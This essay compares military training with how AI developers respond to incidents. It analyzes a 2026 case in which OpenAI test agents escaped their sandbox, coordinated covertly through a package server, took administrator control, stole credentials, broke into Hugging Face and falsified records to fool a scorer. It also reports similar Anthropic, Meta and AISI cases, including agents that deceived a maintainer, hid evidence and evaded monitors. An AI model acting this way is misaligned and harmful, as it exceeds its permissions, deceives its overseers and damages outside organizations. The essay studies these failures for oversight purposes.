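The Air Force held its first Red Flag exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in November 1975. Richard Suter, one of the officers behind it, argued that most aircrew losses in air wars since the First World War had come in a crew's first ten missions. According to Rusing's *Prepare the Fighter Force*, the exercise was meant to let crews fly those ten missions before any war began. Each exercise lasted two weeks and pitted crews against "aggressor" squadrons that imitated the enemy.

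The finding about first missions is weaker than it sounds. Every pilot flies a first mission but fewer fly a twentieth, so losses would cluster early even if nobody learned anything. With a constant 4.5% risk on each mission and a tour of 25 missions, about 54% of all losses would fall in the first ten. Leading Edge Airpower's *Red Flag, Realistic Training, and the U.S. Air Force's Way of War after Vietnam* (2015) makes the stronger claim that a pilot's survival rate in Vietnam improved dramatically after ten missions. That would be better support for Red Flag, although selection could produce the same pattern if weaker pilots tended to be lost earlier.

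The evidence that Red Flag works is mostly testimony. According to Nellis Air Force Base, the commander of the squadron that runs the exercise says past participants often describe their first combat as hard, but not as hard as Red Flag. That is encouraging, but it can't show how they would have done in combat without the exercise.

Red Flag also shows how a realistic exercise can become less realistic while continuing under the same name. In 1989 the Air Force had four aggressor squadrons with 24 aircraft each, of types that the trainees did not fly. Ten years later the exercise had eight to ten old F-16s of its own and borrowed most of its "enemy" pilots and aircraft from ordinary squadrons. The Defense Science Board concluded that this seriously degraded the training. The arrangement also served the borrowed pilots poorly, because they spent their time practicing tactics they would never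 use.

### The National Training Center

The Army's version opened at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, in 1981. Battalions, and later brigades, came for two weeks of mock battles against a permanent opposing force that knew the ground and used the enemy's tactics. Everyone expected the visiting unit to fail at first. Instruments recorded the battles, and in an after-action review the unit frankly discussed what people had and had not done in each engagement.

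The Defense Science Board reports that, around 1987, a unit's likelihood of winning an engagement rose over the two weeks by a factor of 30 for light infantry platoons, 15 for combined-arms teams and five for regiments and brigades. These figures were measured at the training site, so they partly reflect units getting used to one opponent on one piece of desert. The gains were also much smaller for larger units. This may be because platoons had more chances to repeat a fight, but the pattern fits the earlier cases, in which large formations failed to coordinate.

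The other evidence is thin. *Historical Musings on Cost/Benefit Analysis of Military Training* (Horowitz, 2012) describes a study in which units that had driven more miles in preparation did better at the center, but the study had only seven observations. The Defense Science Board admits that its report is more anecdotal than its members would have liked. The Board also says that every first battle the Army fought before 1991 was a disaster, which contradicts Shy's count of five victories.

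The people who coordinate have rarely received this kind of training. The Board found no center where the Army, Navy and Air Force could train together this way. Watts cites a US Joint Forces Command assessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which concluded that training had given American forces an overwhelming tactical advantage, but that critical skills for planning and running whole operations were essentially untrained.

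### How quickly it fades

Skills from intense training can disappear within weeks. At the Navy's bombing school in Fallon, Nevada, 14 hours of flying cut the average miss from about 200 feet to 60. Within 45 days of leaving, pilots were missing by 200 feet again. The Defense Science Board thinks crews' skills had also faded before the 1998 strikes on Iraq, about four months after their training. They hit 40% of their targets on the first night and 70% by the third. At Fallon, they hadn't reached 70% until the third week, so the earlier training may have helped them relearn faster.

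A civilian example is closer to the problem of rare emergencies. General Motors trained half of its mechanics over four years, then found no difference between their repairs and those of the other half. The company believed its cars had become so reliable and so complicated that months passed before a mechanic saw the same fault again, and by then the mechanic had forgotten what to do.

Horowitz reaches a related conclusion from studies of bombing, airdrops and carrier landings. Recent flying hours improved performance, but career hours mattered more, and a little extra training could hardly make up for long experience.

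Air combat is also unusually well suited to practice. Watts notes that pilots have added few, if any, basic maneuvers since the 1960s, so a pattern learned in training is likely to come up in war. Organizations whose emergencies are rare and varied will probably gain less from each rehearsal.

### Conditions for realistic preparation

The record does not support a strong version of premise 4, that only a real crisis can teach. Good training probably teaches people to notice danger, decide quickly in familiar kinds of trouble and find out which tools fail. It has done much less to build trust across large organizations. Whether premise 4 is true of an AI developer therefore depends on how its drills and red teams work.

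Six conditions seem to separate realistic preparation from notional preparation. Topgun, Red Flag and the National Training Center each combined several of these conditions, and nobody has tested them separately. "Supported" here therefore means the evidence favors a condition but doesn't prove it.

1. An opponent free to win: supported. Topgun students and visiting Army units faced skilled people who were trying to beat them. The missile tests used targets that couldn't dodge, and the results were badly wrong.
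2. No script: partly supported. The outcome has to be open, but the whole exercise need not be. Leading Edge Airpower describes aggressor pilots who followed Soviet tactics to some extent until a dogfight began, and then fought as they liked. Whether it also helps to surprise people with the timing is only a plausible guess.
3. The real people and tools: supported for crews and small units. In the 1990s the first US submarine to receive a new set of sonar computers reported that they didn't work. The problem was that the crew had had only a few days of training at the factory. For senior decision-makers the condition is plausible, but exercises have seldom included them in a way that would test it.
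4. A real cost: only plausible. Mock combat removes the greatest cost of all and still seems to teach. General Bradley's complaint about troops who had learned in maneuvers to accept an umpire's ruling suggests that losing should at least hurt. But if a loss can end someone's career, people have a reason to hide their mistakes.
5. An honest review: plausible, and probably important. The Defense Science Board lists frank feedback among the key elements of the training centers and thinks more hierarchical military cultures have struggled to copy it. Somebody also has to act on the findings. Horowitz says that many military "lessons learned" systems mostly record lessons observed, and in a second report the Defense Science Board itself noted that most of its first set of recommendations had not led to any change.
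6. Repetition: the best supported of the six. The bombing scores show both the gain and the loss, and the mechanics at General Motors show what happens when practice is too rare. The right interval is unknown for skills such as judging an ambiguous warning or handing a problem to another team, but an annual exercise would have been far too infrequent for the pilots at Fallon.

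## How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to the break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from attempting such attacks, to measure their full ability. The agents had no permission to use the internet or to communicate with agents in other runs. They found ways to do both, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises.

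According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part in this than the internal prototype. The difficulty of the exercises seems to have been a factor, since 93% of the exercises that the agents mentioned in their messages to one another were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

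The main source for what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided is the company's own technical report of 26 August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), but they studied the behavior of roughly 700 agents rather than the staff's response. OpenAI's report includes a table of events timed to the minute in UTC, which lets us check how long many of the steps took.

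### The warnings before the break-in

The agents communicated through OpenAI's internal package server. In May, agents stuck on training tasks began leaving notes there for other agents. In one of the first, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board, and by 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet from tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep offline.

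Around that date, an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were on the internet without permission. This is the earliest sign that OpenAI reports its staff noticing. The technical report does not name the team or explain what the team did with the information.

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Somebody at OpenAI therefore understood the essentials two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. They seem not to have known that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. Responders found the evidence of this only on 5 July.

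The overloaded server failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt server running with the known holes closed. The same day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. This was quick by the standards of an ordinary server compromise. But according to the technical report, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The rebuild wiped it as a side effect. The hacking tests started again on 7 July.

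WIRED notes that OpenAI never explains why the alert came only the day after the outage. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and 4 July is also a national holiday. Thin staffing would be an obvious explanation for some of the delays, although OpenAI does not mention it.

Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July, when the rebuilt server had been in service for just under 47 hours. By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

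In *What Happened*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI for repairing the server but continuing to train the models that had learned to cheat using it. I think this is the most damaging criticism of this stage.

OpenAI's report says the agents that built the second message board were trained while the first was in use. The responders had fixed a flaw in a server, but the models still tended to look for such flaws.

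Employees may have warned OpenAI before the break-in. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a summary of New York Times reporting on two employees who emailed top executives months beforehand. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule, and the employees say no new security measures followed. The Times reporters saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously.

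### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By the afternoon they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had gone from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers). The last activity inside Hugging Face that OpenAI lists was on Monday 13 July.

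Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company uses a language model to sort through its security records and separate real signals from daily noise. Staff spotted the agents' break-in because several signals, each weak on its own, fitted together. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's later explanation that this was hard because thousands of failed attempts hid the one path that worked.

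The disclosure dates the detection only to "earlier this week", at most five days after the first theft. The responders then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alert system to page somebody within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests the old system had not done so over the weekend of the break-in.

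The responders then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish a defender studying the commands from an attacker planning to use them.

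Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face had not foreseen the problem, and it now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

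Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial reason to like this lesson. Still, the lesson seems sound, and any exercise that used a real attack log would have taught it. Hugging Face was also unusually able to recover because it had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice. A hospital in the same position would probably have lost days.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into a program that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. By then Hugging Face had done much of the analysis without that access.

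### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's disclosure described the attacker as a system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research, that worked from many short-lived sandboxes. It did not name the attacker, because the company did not know who it was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police anyway.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. The published description of the break-in fitted OpenAI's own tests well, and OpenAI had cleaned up after its agents less than two weeks before. The company's account gives no indication that anyone there linked the break-in to those tests that day.

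The discovery began with an alert at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July about unusual use of the package server's credentials. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own network happened between those times. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They then gained administrator control of a cluster.

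Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail of the whole story.

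OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found the server's name. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, a longer conversation that day might have settled the matter three days sooner.

OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July but took longer to shut everything down. Responders blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family and locked away the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Yet OpenAI also says it stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family still receiving some traffic. One explanation is that the company had no complete list of where these models were running. It is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests that responders lacked one in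 July.

### How long each step took

| From | To | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff see the message board (about 26 May) | First theft from Hugging Face (11 July) | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue (27 June) | First theft from Hugging Face (11 July) | 14 days |
| First theft from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | Alert at OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert at OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | OpenAI begins stopping the test (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
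| OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | OpenAI's public admission (21 July) | 1 day |
| OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | Last known version shut down (29 July) | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI's public admission (21 July) | 5 days |

OpenAI was slow to understand the incident but then acted fairly quickly. Detection took nine days if counted from the first theft at Hugging Face to the discovery of the link on 20 July, or 24 days if counted from 26 June, when agents took over OpenAI's own server. The longer figure is arguably fairer, because a developer should notice when its models seize control of its equipment, whether or not anyone else is harmed.

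OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. If the current system shares those improvements, the test is biased in its favor. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the work, and the people who received the alert on 27 June did not.

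### Scoring the two companies

The seven measures of a good response give OpenAI a poor score before 20 July and a much better one afterwards.

| Measure | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who noticed first | Poor: the victim did | Good: its own monitoring worked |
| Time to detect | Poor: 9 or 24 days | Fair: at most five days |
| Time to contain | Mixed: test blocked within about a day, last version found nine days later | Good: intruder out by 16 July at the latest |
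| Telling those affected | Good once it knew | Good: public warning within five days |
| Halting the work | Poor in June and early July, good later | Does not apply |
| Public account | Mixed: full on the agents, thin on the staff | Good: early and detailed |
| Changed practice | Promising but unproven | Promising but unproven |

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Hugging Face. Its staff faced a stranger stealing credentials, a familiar kind of emergency with established procedures, while OpenAI's staff had to recognize that the intruder was their own test. The measures also don't cover prevention, where Hugging Face did less well, since its defenses failed to stop the agents from spreading from one machine to several clusters in half a day.

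OpenAI (2026) stated in its admission of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own network but misleading about who first noticed the break-in at Hugging Face. The same post does, however, credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping that intrusion.

OpenAI did best at informing those affected. It shared what it knew with Hugging Face on the day it found the link. By 28 July it had also found that agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and it was notifying the services' owners.

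OpenAI's record on halting work is harder to judge because it responded in three different ways. In June it let the test run. In July it paused for about two days and made restarting conditional on repairing the server, not on explaining what the models had been doing. After 20 July it paused a major form of training for models it intended to release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff looked for evidence that the models were behaving as intended. This was costly, and a company interested only in appearances would probably not have gone as far.

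Details of the incident became public gradually. Two days after OpenAI's admission, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" on 25 July and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face published a long reconstruction of the incident, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI released its full report 36 days after its admission.

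That report discloses some embarrassing things, including the decision of 27 June, which outsiders might never have discovered. It contains little about who decided what, or why the team that saw the message board in May did not raise an alarm that reached security leaders. Legal caution may partly explain these omissions, since fifteen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's sent a subpoena in the week the report came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and WIRED.

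Since the break-in, Hugging Face has sped up its alerts, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring to the kind of test that went wrong and written a new protocol for misbehaving models. Neither company has yet shown that these changes helped it catch a later incident sooner.

### OpenAI's defense and its critics

OpenAI's defense is that the event was new, that the warnings are clear only in hindsight, and that the company acted fast once it saw the link.

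OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as its investigations continue, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. That helps explain why responders in early July treated a hacked server as an ordinary security breach. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, so OpenAI was probably not alone in underestimating the danger.

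Critics reply that the failures were old ones. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer told WIRED, in an earlier article, that OpenAI's mistakes were "dead simple", and several of the magazine's sources blamed lapses in basic security practice. OpenAI answers that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But it also reports that many research tasks shared a single credential for the package server, which is the kind of shortcut the critics mean. No one should have been surprised that models being tested for hacking ability might hack something, since OpenAI says it has studied cheating on tasks for a decade.

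OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have". Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, had taken the softer position earlier in August, writing on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that investigators had a very different theory at the time.

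Some of the missed warnings are easier to excuse than others. In late May a team saw one agent leave messages and a few others get online, which could easily have looked like a curiosity. By 27 June the responders had a correct description of what the agents were doing in a test of hacking ability, but they let the test continue. How bad that decision was depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, a number OpenAI has not published. The hardest decision to excuse came after 5 July, when the company had evidence that the agents had fully taken over a server. It restarted the tests two days later without finding out how the agents had worked together to do it.

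Stuckey's "we" also obscures who knew what. Security leaders may well have been unaware of the message board, but other people at OpenAI knew about it in May and again in June. The agents had also recorded doubts in their written reasoning, where one described its use of a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had monitors that could read such reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The main problem was that the company had most of the information it needed, but the people and systems that held it did not pass it on. This fits the narrower version of premise 1, though one case can't establish it.

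The claim of fast action holds up best. OpenAI informed Hugging Face within the day and the public a day later, well before it understood everything. The announcement's tone annoyed some people. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and its title did present the two companies as partners addressing an incident. But OpenAI's speed after discovering its role counts for less because the discovery took some luck. OpenAI learned that it was the attacker because its responders offered to help a victim cancel stolen credentials and found that the victim had already cancelled them.

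## Accidents, attacks and systems that adapt: whether an AI incident is like a battle

The agents that broke into Hugging Face regained internet access about two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server they had used to get out. A human enemy might have done the same, but these agents were only trying to pass a test and had no hostility toward OpenAI or Hugging Face. Premise 3, that a serious AI safety incident resembles an adversarial crisis, depends on how much this difference matters to the people responding.

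### Three kinds of emergency

In an accident, nothing opposes the response. A fire can spread to the next building, but it doesn't adapt to what the fire brigade does. Attackers watch the defenders and change their plans in response. An AI system pursuing a task can act much like an attacker without being hostile. If a repair blocks its way, it looks for another route, and it may do so without detecting that anyone is responding.

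| Question | Accident | Attack by people | AI system pursuing a task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a correct repair stay repaired? | Yes | Not while the attackers still want something | Not while the task is unfinished and another route exists |
| Can responders trust the records? | Mostly; errors are not aimed at anyone | No; attackers may falsify them to mislead responders | Partly; the system may alter them if that helps with the task |
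| What ends it? | Fixing the cause | Shutting the attackers out and keeping them out | Ending the task and stopping every copy of the system |

The first test works only if the repair was good. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and promised stricter checks. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed on a faulty software update. The company had made another bad change, and nothing had worked around the first repair.

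One event can also be of different kinds for different responders. To Hugging Face, the July break-in was in practice an attack.

### Sorting the cases

The clearest example of an accident is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote the following month that some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but that its standard tests looked good and it released the update. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nothing resisted the withdrawal, and OpenAI had a known earlier version to go back to.

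The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 was an attack. The state hackers of GTG-1002 lied to Claude about who they were, and they could have returned with new accounts after losing the old ones. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September and spent about ten days working out how large the operation was, banning accounts as it went. Anthropic had a big advantage over most defenders because the attackers depended on a service it could cut off.

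Anthropic's intrusions are harder to classify. In certain hacking exercises, the company told its models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. After OpenAI's admission on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data at a company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before the public registry removed it.

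Anthropic acted quickly once it began the review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, had found all three intrusions by Friday, and notified the organizations on Monday. But the earliest intrusion dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

In that first account, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. On that reading they were accidents, in which somebody left access open and the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. A later assessment by Anthropic withdrew much of this. When researchers re-ran the model from the package case with edited evidence, making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behavior. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In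 July the company had also praised a different model for stopping once it recognized a real target, but in most re-runs that model kept attacking.

The later assessment also disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

These intrusions don't show whether a repair would have held, because nobody tried to repair anything while the models were running. On the second test, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, so the logs of what the models did seem sound. The models' explanations were less reliable. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the package case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The cases fall between an accident and a system pursuing its task.

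Meta's incident looks more like an accident, at least from what the company disclosed in early August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. Meta promised a full retrospective. Since Anthropic's first classification was revised after closer study, the classification of Meta's incident should be provisional too.

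The clearest case of a system working around people comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

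AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. That ended the episode, as one would expect of a system pursuing a task, whereas state hackers would still have wanted to get in the next day.

The July break-in was the same kind of incident as AISI's case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked out early on how to produce the answers to their exercises. But they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their work for cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, although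 all the ones they found were obvious small-scale tests.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors read a different log.

Agents also passed on what they had learned, which makes this kind of emergency harder to end than the table suggests, because stopping one agent does little if the next can use what it left behind. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found secret keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain control of the package server. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created.

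### How much experience the developers had

Premise 2 is that AI developers have never faced a real adversarial crisis. This is false if it refers to attacks by people. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, disclosed in January 2010 that hackers operating from China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had tried to infect its employees' computers by email. Anthropic faced the group it called GTG-1002. The large developers employ security staff to deal with such opponents, and some of those staff had done the same work elsewhere. The developers also had plenty of experience with accidents, since they run services with hundreds of millions of users and those services break.

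AI organizations had much less experience of containing a system that adapts. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are a lot of evidence of misbehavior but weaker evidence of practice in responding, because a researcher can find a faked result in a transcript weeks later without anyone having had to stop the agent.

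Anthropic's fourth intrusion happened in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face break-in, but Anthropic did not learn of it until August. An army could hardly fail to notice its first battle, but an AI developer can miss its first serious incident and so gain no experience from it.

Experience with human attackers might have helped OpenAI's responders. Gary Klein's research suggests that earlier cases help people when the new one resembles them, and staff who have dealt with state hackers expect an evicted intruder to try again. But in early July, OpenAI repaired its server and let the tests resume. The responders knew the intruder was one of the company's own tests, and perhaps for that reason they did not respond as they would have to an outsider. OpenAI has not published enough about their reasoning to confirm this.

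So premise 2 is too broad. In July 2026, AI developers had experience with accidents and human attackers, but little experience containing their own systems.

### The case for calling them industrial accidents

Many critics think it is a mistake to talk of enemies and battles at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) offers a different model. Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators can't see as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because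 he thought they were common.

The main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators faced badly misleading instrument readings even though no opponent was involved. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

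Much of the July break-in fits this account. OpenAI ran the package server partly so that agents would not need to contact the public internet, but they got out through it. Perrow had warned that safety devices can create new ways to fail, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. The people who created the exercises estimated that 30–40% of them might be impossible to solve as intended, and such exercises pushed agents to look for other ways. AISI found that a mistake in its own instructions had led agents in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. One supplier's configuration error led to all four of Anthropic's intrusions and, if Irregular is right, to Meta's as well.

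Tight coupling fits the OpenAI incident less well, because staff had much longer to respond than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had minutes. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff already had a correct description of what the agents were doing.

Other critics focus more on decisions than on design. They object that the term "rogue AI" makes a company's choices sound like something that happened to it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), was surprised that the companies had not monitored such tests in real time. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks about the company's containment and how it authorizes tests with weaker safeguards. AISI concedes that the criticism applies to it too, because it had accepted the risk of open internet access with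 earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The critics are right about the causes, since people chose to switch off the safeguards, leave the networks open and let the tests run. If those choices were the whole problem, developers would do better to study aviation and nuclear power than Kasserine Pass, and the remedy would be better engineering and more independent layers of protection. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends such layers to companies that use agents, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others.

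But layers offer less protection against a system that can search for a way through than against an accident, in which holes line up by chance. Suppose there are three layers, and each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of finding a hole. If an intruder has to get through all three in a single attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,500 attempts succeeds is about 0.15%. If agents can instead work on one layer at a time, keep what they find and share it, 500 attempts on each layer will open all three about 98% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the July agents did search in this second way.

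Accident theory doesn't fully describe an adaptive system, even when human error caused every hole in the defenses. Human error and an active opponent often occur together. At Kasserine, American officers left key heights unguarded, and the Germans took advantage of it.

Several of those closest to the events have also moved away from describing them as pure accidents. Anthropic revised its first classification, and OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. The companies' classifications deserve some suspicion, because a developer accused of basic security lapses may prefer to talk about unprecedented AI behavior, while one that sells the model involved may prefer to blame the test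 environment. Anthropic's revision is more persuasive because it went against the company's interest.

The battle comparison therefore holds only in part. A serious AI incident can resemble a battle in two ways that matter a great deal to responders, since repairs may not hold and the records may be misleading. But unlike a general facing an enemy, OpenAI could end the agents' task whenever it chose, provided it knew where they were running, because they ran on its own computers. Retraining is a slower remedy, also with no military equivalent, but so far it has been incomplete. In Anthropic's imitation of the package case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

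### If the July agents had been fighting the responders

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about avoiding detection by people. When Hugging Face shut them out, some waited for their access to come back, and one blamed an overloaded service. Agents with the same abilities would probably have been harder to stop if they had been trying to defeat OpenAI's responders.

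First, agents trying to stay hidden would have had reason to avoid the scanning and the outage that drew attention to them in June and early July. OpenAI might then have reached mid-July with no sign that anyone had taken over its server.

An opponent might still have set off the alert of 19 July, but it would have tried to use the stolen monitoring credentials to keep the responders from seeing what was happening. The agents held those credentials for nearly three hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs. If the agents had also deleted the files they left on an outside service, the two companies might have kept investigating the same incident separately.

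The investigation would also have been less trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to study, most far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. The same model had taken part in the break-in. They noticed no lies in its analysis but say they can't rule them out.

None of this happened, and OpenAI still took 24 days to understand what its agents had done. The delay is some evidence of how OpenAI performs when the other side is barely paying attention to it. It would presumably do worse against a determined opponent.

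The imagined agents may also have had a harder time. If they had needed to hide their messages, 1,200 agents could not have organized themselves so easily. The real agents also wrote their plans to deceive quite openly in their reasoning, which a monitor can read if it is switched on. Agents that kept their plans out of their reasoning would be more dangerous, but they might also find long projects harder.

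Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the gap between the real agents and the imagined ones is small. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky but easily could have been if they had focused on human investigators. They would not have needed to be hostile. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer because they thought it would read their transcripts and decide whether they passed, but OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. If they had expected a person to read them, wanting to pass would have given them a reason to deceive that person.

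## Response plans: when a document changes what people do

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan when its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew roughly what the agents were doing but still let the test continue. Either the plan did not cover what they saw or they did not apply it, and OpenAI's technical report leaves it unclear which.

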